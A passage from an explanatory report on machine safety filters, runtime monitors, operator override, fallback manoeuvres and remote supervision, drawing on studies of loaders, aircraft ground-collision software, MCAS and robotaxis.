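4. If the operator requests 5 m/s, the closest permitted command is 3 m/s. If the operator requests 2 m/s, the filter changes nothing.

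The filter repeats the calculation many times as the vehicle gets closer.

| Gap to the person | Margin h | Permitted speed | Request for 5 m/s becomes | Request for 2 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m | 5 m/s | 5 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 8 m | 6 m | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The operator who keeps requesting 5 m/s feels the machine slow down progressively from 12 metres, with no sudden stop.

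The table assumes that the machine reaches the permitted speed instantly, which a real vehicle can't do. If a person steps out 8 metres ahead of a vehicle doing 5 m/s, the permitted speed is 3 m/s. But with the half-second delay and 2 m/s² braking used earlier for the haul truck, the vehicle needs 8.75 metres to stop and hits the person. The brakes can be too weak at higher speeds even when the person is in view all along. To follow the permitted speed, a vehicle has to slow at γ times its current speed, which is 1.5 m/s² at 3 m/s and 2.5 m/s² at 5 m/s. With 2 m/s² braking, it can follow this filter only up to 4 m/s. The designer can lower γ, so that the slowing starts earlier, or include the stopping distance in h.

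If the person walks towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, the permitted speed halves to 1.5 m/s at 8 metres and falls to zero at 5 metres. At shorter distances, the vehicle can only meet the condition by reversing, which may endanger someone else. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, points out that as well as solving the equation correctly, the filter needs up-to-date estimates with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can physically carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation has no solution.

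### Checking that a stop is still possible

A predictive safety filter accounts for stopping distance by simulating the next few seconds. It accepts a command only if the machine could still come safely to rest afterwards. Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, built one for a 23-tonne Caterpillar 966 loader. Their filter checks commands from a learned driving program, but it would work in much the same way on a person's commands.

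Four times a second, the filter predicts the paths of the loader's front and rear halves over the next 3.75 seconds. Both halves must stay clear of every obstacle, and the loader must be able to stop from its last predicted position without reaching one. If the program's plan fails this test, the filter finds the plan closest to the original that passes. Earlier filters of this type could leave a machine drifting away from its route after an intervention, so this one also steers the loader back. In simulation, it avoided every obstacle and kept closer to the route than existing filters did. On the real loader, it ran in real time under production conditions.

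The loader's behaviour shows how much error such a filter has to allow for. Its prediction model assumes flat ground. On a slope, with the driving program working alone, the loader overshot the point where it changes from reverse to forward and strayed 1.54 metres from its path, which would use up most of a 2-metre minimum gap. In another test, the loader's speed lagged a varying command by about 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds with a conventional controller. At 3 m/s, the loader travels almost 4 metres in 1.3 seconds. A correction sent through the ordinary speed control therefore cannot replace a brake that acts directly.

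Filters for other machines allow for the same problem by leaving a margin of distance. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) sets the limits for a heavy robotic arm short of the real wall and ceiling, and tightens the safety condition further in case the arm does not follow its commands exactly.

### What operators notice

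A filter can withstand even deliberate misuse by the operator. In an experiment reported in *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), an operator tried to crash a drone into a tree trunk and then a spruce. The filter slowed and deflected the drone both times.

How the correction feels also depends on when it starts. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters with 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator. One filter did nothing until the last possible moment and then took over completely. The other started earlier and made the smallest change that kept the car safe. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the least-change filter than with the last-moment filter, and the car was at least as safe. Compared with no assistance, the least-change filter improved safety and satisfaction without reducing the drivers' sense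 of control.

The gentler filter also slows operators who intended to brake in time. In the 8-metre example, the least-change filter already limits the vehicle to 3 m/s at 8 metres, even if the operator intended to brake at 6 metres. At that speed, a last-moment system with a half-second delay would not brake until the gap was 5.75 metres. The difference hardly matters on a racetrack, where the point is to drive at the limit, but a loader operator who approaches a truck hundreds of times a shift may well prefer a filter that intervenes less.

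One partial solution is to tell the filter what the operator is trying to approach. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a remotely operated robot whose filter excludes the object the operator has selected, so the robot can touch the switch while keeping clear of everything around it. A loader's filter could exclude the truck being filled in the same way. The exclusion would have to cover only the truck, because a driver may be standing next to it.

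### A small monitor over a complex controller

A short, fixed rule is much easier to check than a large neural network, so a runtime monitor uses a simple, separately checked component to watch the complex one and take over at a set limit.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Sha summed up in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts, here applied to deep learning:

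- a high-performance controller, which does the work but offers no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simpler and usually performs less well;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in control.

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021). The standard adds a component that checks incoming data before the monitor uses it, and calls the safe controller a recovery function. Its first worked example is automatic ground-collision avoidance. It also allows a person to replace either controller. A pilot can be the backup for an AI autopilot, or the monitor can supervise the pilot and hand control to an automatic recovery function. On a machine that corrects its operator, the operator has the role that the standard otherwise gives to unproven software.

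*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explains two of the revised standard's requirements. First, the monitor and the recovery function must be as dependable as the supervised function would need to be without them. If a controller failure could kill someone, a hastily written monitor is not acceptable. Second, every operating point must have a monitor that can detect the problem and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. For example, a loader that can reverse too fast for its rear camera's range needs a longer-range sensor or a speed limit.

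The trigger also has to come early enough for the recovery to finish. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a Simplex design on a vehicle that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The vehicle stayed within that limit, with an average of one brief intervention per run. The calculations had worked in simulation, but they needed extra safety margins on the real vehicle because the model didn't include some of the vehicle's dynamics.

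A monitor mainly protects against bad decisions. It can't correct a perception error that it shares with the component it supervises. If the camera software does not detect a worker, and the monitor gets its list of people from the same software, the monitor calculates a safe gap and does not intervene. A monitor that supervises a human operator has the same limitation, but the operator may see the worker directly.

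A separate sensor helps to the extent that it fails independently of the existing one. Suppose a camera misses one person in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, the pair misses one person in 100,000. A monitor that relies on the camera alone still misses one in 1,000. A real pair falls between these figures, since a stockpile can hide a worker from both sensors. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) stresses that drawing the monitor as a separate box does not make it independent, and that a safety case has to examine shared power, processors, communication, timing and memory as well as sensors.

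*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents runtime monitors as a complement to testing and verification before release, because no amount of either can cover everything the machine will encounter. That seems right, but monitors have the same limit, since their designers have to anticipate which dangers they should detect.

### Whether the operator can cancel

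The designer also has to decide whether the operator can override the correction. A switch like the one on Caterpillar's rollers lets the operator cancel correct interventions as well as false ones, but without a switch the operator depends entirely on the system being right.

Road-vehicle rules mix the two approaches. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop. The driver can end it by steering with enough force for long enough, or by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating. The system may still block the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision.

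The force threshold matters because people touch controls by accident. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment that included traded and shared control. Under traded control, a driver who applied more than 0.2 newton metres to the steering wheel got complete control, and the automation began to return only after the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second. Under shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel what the automation was doing and push against it. The threshold would have to be much higher in a bouncing dump truck, which would make it harder for the operator to cancel a correction in an emergency.

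Karakaya tested cancellation directly in Munich. In a moving-base driving simulator, 56 people rode in an automated car that met an obstacle on a motorway and stopped, either in its lane or on the hard shoulder. One group could intervene, but the other could not, or at least not fully, because the researchers had disconnected the pedals and the steering wheel kept turning with the manoeuvre and strongly resisted the driver.

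About 64% of participants intervened in at least one of the two manoeuvres, and blocking did not significantly affect whether they did. Most who intervened tried to overtake the obstacle on the left. This led to four accidents, because drivers did not reliably notice traffic approaching from behind. The blocked group had more accidents and dangerous moments in total than the group free to intervene. Some blocked drivers forced the wheel round against the resistance and then could not use the pedals to brake or accelerate.

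This is evidence against partial blocking, but it has little bearing on complete blocking, which Karakaya concludes would require steering without a mechanical link between the wheel and the road. The comparison also favours the system because its manoeuvre always worked as planned. Interventions could therefore cause accidents but never prevent one that the system would have caused, whereas on a real machine some cancellations would prevent accidents.

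People intervened because the car was doing something they considered wrong. In an earlier video survey of 49 people, only about 12% chose stopping in the lane when the car was in the right-hand lane, and the most popular option was to go around the obstacle. In a later simulator study, 36 drivers used a head-up display that marked the obstacle and the car's planned path, and a version that also recommended what to do. When traffic occupied the lane to the left, 70% of drivers went left anyway with the basic display, compared with 21% with the recommendations. Recommending a better response reduced dangerous interventions while leaving drivers in control.

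These were car drivers who had to work out the situation from scratch because the automation had been driving for them. A loader operator is already driving when the brake comes on, and so probably understands the scene better. But the operator is also in the middle of an action and may resist the correction more strongly.

### When a correction keeps coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the opposite danger, that a system can override people when it is wrong. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

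On Lion Air Flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the active sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with the trim switches, but MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after the captain released them. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that relying on a single sensor had made MCAS vulnerable, and that the lack of guidance on it in manuals and training had made it harder for the crew to respond. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

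Each MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. This limit gave little protection, because the pilot's own correction reset the system, which could then move the stabiliser by up to another 2.5 degrees. Uzun and Yildiz cite MCAS as a case where a fixed assignment of authority and faulty sensor data led the system to intervene repeatedly when it should not have.

The crew could cancel MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser trim. The crew of the same Lion Air aircraft had done this on the previous flight and landed safely. But they first had to work out what was wrong while the false reading set off several other warnings. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an unintended activation had not reproduced those warnings. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they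 could not move the stabiliser by hand. A cancel switch is useful only if the operator recognises the fault in time and can still control the machine after using the switch.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate when they disagree. It activates only once for each event, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. All three changes also apply to industrial machines. The limit on repetition is the easiest to forget, particularly for quality corrections, which are small and frequent. If a system may raise a setting by at most 2% at a time and a faulty sensor triggers ten increases in a row, the setting ends about 22% too high, even though each increase was within the limit.

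### Handing control back

If the system returns control too readily, control can switch rapidly between the operator and the system, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the brake engages when a person is within 6 metres and releases beyond 6 metres. A worker who shifts from foot to foot at that distance makes the machine stop and start. Nagarajan and colleagues advise designers to guard against chattering. Designers commonly set the brake to release at a larger distance, such as 8 metres, or to wait a few seconds before releasing.

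The machine may also lurch forward if the operator's foot is still on the accelerator when the brake releases. Designers can prevent this by requiring the operator to return the pedal or lever to neutral first. The system should also signal clearly whether it or the operator is in control, because people can lose track, a problem known as mode confusion.

Frequent handovers may also mean that something is wrong with the operator's task or the monitor's limit. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard suggested treating repeated recoveries during one flight as a possible sign that the supervised function was performing badly, and urged manufacturers to minimize false triggers. Managers should be careful about drawing the same conclusion about a human operator, since skilled operators who work close to trucks may trigger the most interventions.

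### When stopping is the wrong answer

Most safety interventions end by stopping the machine. This is usually a good choice because it removes the machine's kinetic energy and gives people time to think. But stopping may not remove a danger that comes from the machine's position, its load or the process inside it.

| Situation | What an immediate stop can cause | A fallback that may be safer |
|---|---|---|
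| Loaded truck on a steep slope | It slides on a wet surface, or rolls if hot brakes fail to hold it | Slow with the retarder and stop where the ground is level |
| Crane with a suspended load | The load swings into people or structures | Slow gradually, then lower the load into a clear area |
| Vehicle in traffic | Others run into it or can't get past | Continue slowly to a place off the road |
| Reactor that generates heat | Heat builds up once stirring and cooling stop | Stop the feed but keep stirring and cooling |
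| Vessel pouring molten metal | Metal solidifies in the equipment or continues to flow | Finish the pour or return the vessel upright |

Stopping a crane abruptly can create a new hazard. If a trolley moving at speed v stops dead, a load on a rope of length L swings about v√(L/g) to each side, where g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 m/s with a 10-metre rope, that is roughly 1 metre. The load could then hit a person standing half a metre beyond its stopping point, who would have been safe if the trolley had moved as planned.

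Autonomous cars provide the best-documented comparison for traffic. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of cars that stopped when their software was uncertain. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district, clustering in the traffic lanes and blocking narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026 one stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered the car out of the way.

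The collection can't show how often stopping causes harm, because it includes only reported incidents and leaves out stops that prevented a crash. It does show that software can evaluate a stop solely by the vehicle's own collision risk, without accounting for others who need the road. A haul truck that stops across the only ramp out of a pit could delay an ambulance in the same way.

Where a vehicle stops also affects how well other drivers can react. In Karakaya's last study, 35 people drove manually near automated cars that had met an obstacle. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left to imitate a driver taking over, and worst when it stopped in its lane. Mines can use this finding by building pull-in areas along haul roads, though a truck with failed brakes or steering may not reach them.

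A machine can also have several safe states. The ASTM standard allows more than one recovery function, so a crane could stop at once with an empty hook but slow gradually with a load. This makes the monitor more complicated because it has to detect whether the hook is loaded. Each added option weakens the original argument for a small component that engineers can check completely.

Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal-risk stop is only the least risky state available at the time and may not be safe. They list nearly 30 reasons an automated car might have to stop, from flash ice to a lost radio connection. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may move off again only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The rules contain no procedure for a vehicle whose fault remains, so somebody has to decide whether leaving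 it on the shoulder is more dangerous than driving it away damaged.

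## What changes when monitoring and control are remote

The corrections described so far need no outside connection, because the sensors, software and brakes are all on the machine. Once a machine is linked to a control room or its manufacturer, people elsewhere can watch it, advise its operator, change its settings, or command it to move or stop. The table shows roughly how much delay each can tolerate.

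| Remote function | Example | Tolerable delay | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | A manager receives a video of an emergency stop | Minutes or hours | The machine stores the video and sends it later |
| Advising | An expert recommends a slower feed rate | Seconds to minutes | The operator decides alone |
| Changing settings | An engineer lowers a speed limit | Seconds to minutes | The machine keeps the last approved value |
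| Commanding motion or a stop | An operator drives a loader from an office | Tenths of a second | The machine carries out its own fallback |

Automatic safety interventions have to run on the machine. If a truck has to send sensor data to a remote computer and receive a brake command back, a 200-millisecond round trip adds about 2.2 metres to its stopping distance at 40 km/h. A designer could allow for that, but the automatic brake would still fail whenever the network failed. A remote stop button is a useful addition, for example to halt all traffic when a pit wall starts to move.

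*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives similar advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and partners in six countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance warns that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of such equipment, which matters more when the AI takes part in control. It also tells owners to ask whether a vendor's product can work without continuous internet access.

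### When advice works as a command

Remote advice can have the same effect as a command if the machine acts on it without anyone on site checking. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), for example, explains that the company's remote staff answer queries from its robotaxis' driving software but do not drive the cars. The software can use or reject the answers.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the preliminary report in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash.

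The car had stopped correctly, but the remote answer cancelled the stop. The software could have rejected the advice but did not, probably because it was unsure about the bus when it asked. An industrial machine that asks a remote expert whether the shape behind it is a person would have the same weakness.

### Slow links and old pictures

In 2026 US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies about the delay between their vehicles and remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At Motional, data took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote worker and 80 milliseconds to return. A vehicle moving at 40 km/h would travel 4.2 metres during that round trip, not counting the distance it covers while the person reacts.

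Average delay is also a poor basis for a safety limit. May Mobility reported a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500. According to the senator's report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote advice. These figures come from public roads. Delays may be shorter in a mine with its own radio network, or longer where rock blocks the signal.

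Old data can be more dangerous than no data. A frozen picture of an empty road looks just like a live one, and after two seconds the truck has travelled 22 metres. One precaution is for the machine to stamp each image with the time on its own clock, and for every command to carry the stamp of the image the operator was looking at. The machine can then reject the command if that image is too old. Because this method uses only the machine's clock, the operator's clock doesn't have to match it.

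If the link is slow but still working, the machine can slow down instead of stopping, as *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out. If the round trip lengthens from 200 to 400 milliseconds, halving the speed from 40 to 20 km/h keeps the distance travelled during the delay at 2.2 metres.

### When the link drops

The simplest response to a lost link is to continue with the last command. This is dangerous for a moving vehicle, because nobody is steering and the road may bend. It is often right for a process setting, since a dryer that was running well a minute ago will probably run well for another minute. But if the last command opened a valve to fill a tank, holding that command will overflow the tank.

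Many remote-driving projects have chosen to stop the vehicle at once when the link is lost, which seems safer. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated such stops using drone recordings of traffic on a straight city street. They took about 186,000 moments when one vehicle was following another and assumed that the vehicle in front was driven remotely, lost its link and braked. They used two models of how the driver behind would brake, so each result in the table is a range.

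| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions when the front vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Collisions when it brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These are shares of the starting moments, many of which come from the same pair of vehicles a fraction of a second apart. They don't show how often crashes would happen, because the simulation doesn't include how often links fail. The simulation also counts only collisions from behind. This makes gentle braking look safer than it is, because a vehicle that brakes gently has more time to hit something ahead or leave its lane. Even so, the simulation shows that stopping at once can be dangerous on a busy street.

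A mine can reduce this danger because it controls the traffic. If two trucks travel at 40 km/h and brake equally hard, a following operator who takes 2 seconds to react needs a gap of 22 metres. If the truck behind is 20% heavier but has the same braking force, the operator needs about 28 metres. A mine that enforces a 50-metre gap could reasonably let a truck on level ground stop as soon as it loses its link.

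The designer also has to decide how long the link must be silent before the machine treats it as lost. A limit of 0.3 seconds would stop the truck at every brief dropout, while a limit of 2 seconds would let it travel 22 metres before it began to brake.

If the link to the remote operator fails, automatic emergency braking can't take over the driving, because it acts only when a collision is imminent. A machine that may have to continue to a safe place needs some ability to steer itself. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a "free corridor", which shows the remote operator the path the vehicle would take if the link failed. The operator has to keep that path clear, but someone may still step into it after the link fails.

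*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a safe stop without a connection. This rule is more convincing than allowing remote driving wherever the signal is usually good, because even a good signal can fail. At a mine, it might permit remote driving on a level road with pull-in areas but forbid it on a ramp where the truck could not stop safely on its own.

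### One fault on every machine

A remote link also allows a manufacturer to change the software on thousands of machines overnight. An update can quickly correct a dangerous fault, but it can also spread one. If that single fault makes many machines fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose 500 operators each carry out one manoeuvre, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. On average they make half an error between them. If their errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in six billion. Now suppose all 500 machines receive the same new braking threshold, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong for that manoeuvre. The average is still half an error, but there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 errors at once.

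Human errors are partly correlated because operators share training, rosters and badly designed roads, but people can often compensate for each other. If one operator drifts across a haul road, the operator coming the other way can stop. Two trucks whose software misreads the road in the same way may both fail to brake.

A faulty correction spreads in the same way. Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software after several had passed stopped school buses. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026 to examine whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the update. The count isn't adjusted for how far the cars drove before and after the update,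 so it doesn't show that the update had no effect. But any remaining weakness in the update was on every car that received it.

Manufacturers can limit such damage by updating a few machines first. The rarer the fault they want to find, the longer they should wait before updating the rest. Suppose a new version fails dangerously once in 10,000 manoeuvres, and each machine makes 400 manoeuvres a day. With five machines updated, it would take 15 days to reach a 95% chance of at least one failure. After two days the chance would be 33%. If the manufacturer updated all 500 machines at once, it could expect about 20 dangerous failures on the first day.

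Someone also has to notice the failure, which is difficult when the failure is a missed intervention. The first group of machines should be spread across different sites, including dusty, steep and foggy ones.

Every record of an intervention should include the versions of the detector, the sensor software and the thresholds, so that investigators tracing a fault know which software was running at the time. CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with their times, under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. Without these records, an investigator may be unable to tell whether a truck braked because of its operator's driving or because someone had changed a setting remotely the night before. CISA also advises buyers to request a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product.

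Rollback means returning a machine to an earlier version. It works best if the machine keeps a complete copy of that version, including the thresholds, because nobody has tested the old detector with the new thresholds. Rolling back can also reopen a security hole that the update had closed. If neither version is acceptable, the site needs another way to work, and CISA advises owners to keep conventional automation or manual control as a fallback. The safety case is the place to decide whether a changed version needs fresh approval.

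### Who may send a command

Ruter, a transport company in the Oslo region that says it runs half of Norway's public transport (Fortune, 2025), tested two electric buses in an isolated environment inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics. Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection, so in theory it could stop the bus or put it out of service. The other bus, from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, could not receive updates remotely.

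Yutong denied that anyone could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). Both accounts could be true, because cutting the power can stop a bus without access to the brakes. Ruter reported only a possibility, not actual misuse. It responded by developing firewalls and delaying signals to the buses so it can inspect updates before they arrive.

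EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026) reports that a Danish review found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to Chinese buses. That suggests owners should ask every manufacturer about remote access. A manufacturer's home country can still matter, and CISA warns that foreign suppliers may have to obey their governments against a customer's interests.

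DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) relays a CNN report, based on an unnamed source, that Russian troops took 27 machines from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine and moved them to Chechnya. According to the report, the combine harvesters would not start because someone had locked them remotely. An attacker with the same access could lock a region's harvesters during the harvest.

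A machine can check a remote command before carrying it out:

1. It verifies the sender's digital signature, which requires a secret key to produce.
2. It confirms that the command names this machine and has a new sequence number. An attacker then can't record an old command to release the brakes and send it again.
3. It checks what the sender may do. A mechanic may be allowed to read fault codes but not to move the machine.
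4. It compares the command with fixed limits and with the machine's current state.

A thief with a stolen credential can pass the first three checks, because a signature proves that the sender has the key, not who the sender is. The thief could watch the cameras or stop every machine the credential covers. A small change to a threshold could be worse, because if the automatic brake engaged two metres too late, the fault might go unnoticed until the brake failed to save someone. A thief who had the manufacturer's key for signing updates could replace the checks.

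Designers can limit the harm an attacker can do by using separate keys for each machine, credentials that expire quickly, and limits that no remote user can change. They can also require a second person's approval for updates, or a physical key switch on the machine. Stop commands are harder to protect, because checks strict enough to prevent an attacker from halting the whole site could also block a genuine emergency stop if a credential has expired. Machines therefore still need a stop button that works without the network.

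Many sites lack much simpler protections. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment had default passwords or no passwords, or was on the internet when it should not have been. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to that network. This works well for remote monitoring, but a site that accepts remote commands has to let some messages in.

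### One supervisor and many machines

A remote supervisor doesn't have time to check an emergency brake intervention before it takes effect, even when watching only one machine. If the supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to react and the signal's round trip takes 200 milliseconds, a truck at 40 km/h travels 19 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 5.6 metres with the on-board system.

CISA advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. For emergency braking, a person can't approve each intervention as it happens, but can approve the thresholds in advance and review interventions afterwards. Changes to settings can usually wait for approval.

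In practice, each remote supervisor covers many machines. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found no jurisdiction that required one remote operator for each driverless vehicle, and argued that companies may never choose that ratio because it would save so little money. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The company says these staff do not continuously monitor the cars.

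*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates road trucks that people drive remotely. With one operator for every two trucks, the average wait for an operator stayed below 20 minutes. Losses rose steeply when there were fewer than six operators for every ten trucks. Trucks can share operators because they spend time parked between trips, when a 20-minute wait may be acceptable. The simulation measures time in the queue but not how well a tired or distracted person drives, so its ratios are weak evidence about safe workload.

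A simple queue shows why waits grow so quickly. Suppose each machine asks for help on average every 30 minutes, at random, and each request takes about a minute to handle. If ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy and s the average time per request, a standard formula gives the average wait as

ρ s / (1 − ρ)

Going from 20 machines to 27 raises the share of time the supervisor is busy from two-thirds to 90%, and the average wait from 2 minutes to 9. The formula behind these figures leaves out the time a person needs to understand a new scene after switching machines. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operation at road works, lists this delay among the open problems, along with how many vehicles one person can manage.

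Requests can also arrive all at once. If a faulty update or a network failure stops all 20 machines together, the last one waits about 19 minutes for help. A site that relies on remote supervisors therefore needs enough people nearby to deal with many stopped machines at the same time.

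## How often interventions are right, wrong or missing

How many stopped machines a site has to deal with depends partly on how often its systems intervene without good reason. To find out, somebody has to go through a period of work and count three things:

- A, the dangerous or wasteful errors where the system intervened in time;
- M, the missed interventions, including those that came too late;
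- F, the false interventions.

If H is the number of operating hours in the period, these counts give three measures.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protection rate | A / (A + M) | How many of the errors the system catches |
| False interventions per hour | F / H | How often operators get a needless correction |
| Share right | A / (A + F) | How likely an intervention is to be correct |

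A bad system can score very well on any one of these measures. The next table compares three invented systems, each running for 1,000 hours in which operators make ten dangerous errors.

| System | In time (A) | Missed (M) | False (F) | Protection rate | False per hour | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 10 | 0 | 2,000 | 100% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Very cautious | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 100% |
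| In between | 9 | 1 | 50 | 90% | 0.05 | 15% |

The sensitive system catches every error but intervenes needlessly twice an hour, so operators would probably soon look for a way to disable it. The cautious system is right every time it acts, but it misses eight errors out of ten. A broken system that never acts has no false interventions. Because the share of interventions that are right also falls as operators improve, buyers can't use it to compare products that work in different places.

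False interventions are the easiest to count, because the machine brakes and the operator can explain why it should not have. A missed intervention may go unrecorded unless someone gets hurt or reports a near miss. Dangerous errors are also rare. Suppose a mine runs 50 trucks for 6,000 hours each per year, with one false intervention every 100 operating hours and one dangerous error every 10,000. The fleet would have 3,000 false interventions a year but only 30 dangerous errors. Even if the system caught all 30, the mine could conclude with 95% confidence only that the protection rate was above about 90%. Evaluators can therefore measure false interventions during real work, but usually need simulations or staged tests to estimate the protection rate.

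### A ground-collision system for light aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, sponsored a study that used both approaches on one system. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) evaluated software that NASA designed to take over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, using a version for the Cessna 172, a common light aircraft. The researchers, at the University of Tulsa, were not completely independent of the system, because they built the autopilot that flew its recoveries and Hook had published with one of the NASA engineers.

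The software repeatedly predicts three escape paths: a climbing turn to the left, a straight climb and a climbing turn to the right. It compares each path with a digital map of the terrain and rules out any that would pass within 50 feet (15 metres) of the ground. It takes over only when it is about to rule out the last remaining path, which gives the pilot as long as possible to react.

To estimate the protection rate, the researchers simulated flights over 2,500 square miles of southern California, flat in the north and mountainous in the south:

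1. A program chose a random position, speed, bank angle and wind.
2. It rejected any starting point where the software would have taken over immediately, since the aircraft was already in danger.
3. An autopilot flew the simulated Cessna towards the ground.
4. If the collision software activated, a second autopilot flew the escape path.
5. The researchers compared the flight path with separate terrain data and counted a crash if the two touched.

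The researchers ran 64,493 simulations. The software activated in 49,804 of them, and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of those, which gives a protection rate of 98.45%. This rate covers only the simulations in which the software activated, although the study's summary gives it alongside the figure of more than 60,000 conditions. In nearly all the other simulations, the software did not activate and the aircraft did not crash. In one trial the software did not activate when it should have, but the researchers discarded that trial because the aircraft had started very close to the terrain.

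The protection rate also depends on the mix of conditions. Crashes were more common in the mountains, and many happened at speeds close to a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. A pilot who flew only in the mountains would therefore have less protection than average. The rate was also lower for left escape turns (96.61%) than for right ones (98.78%), which means left turns failed nearly three times as often. The researchers suspect that the path prediction did not match the simulated aircraft's left turns well enough.

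Every simulated aircraft carried one pilot and the same amount of fuel. The team had also tuned the path prediction to the autopilot that flew the recoveries. A real Cessna with passengers and a worn engine would climb less well, so its protection rate could be lower.

### Where the false activations came from

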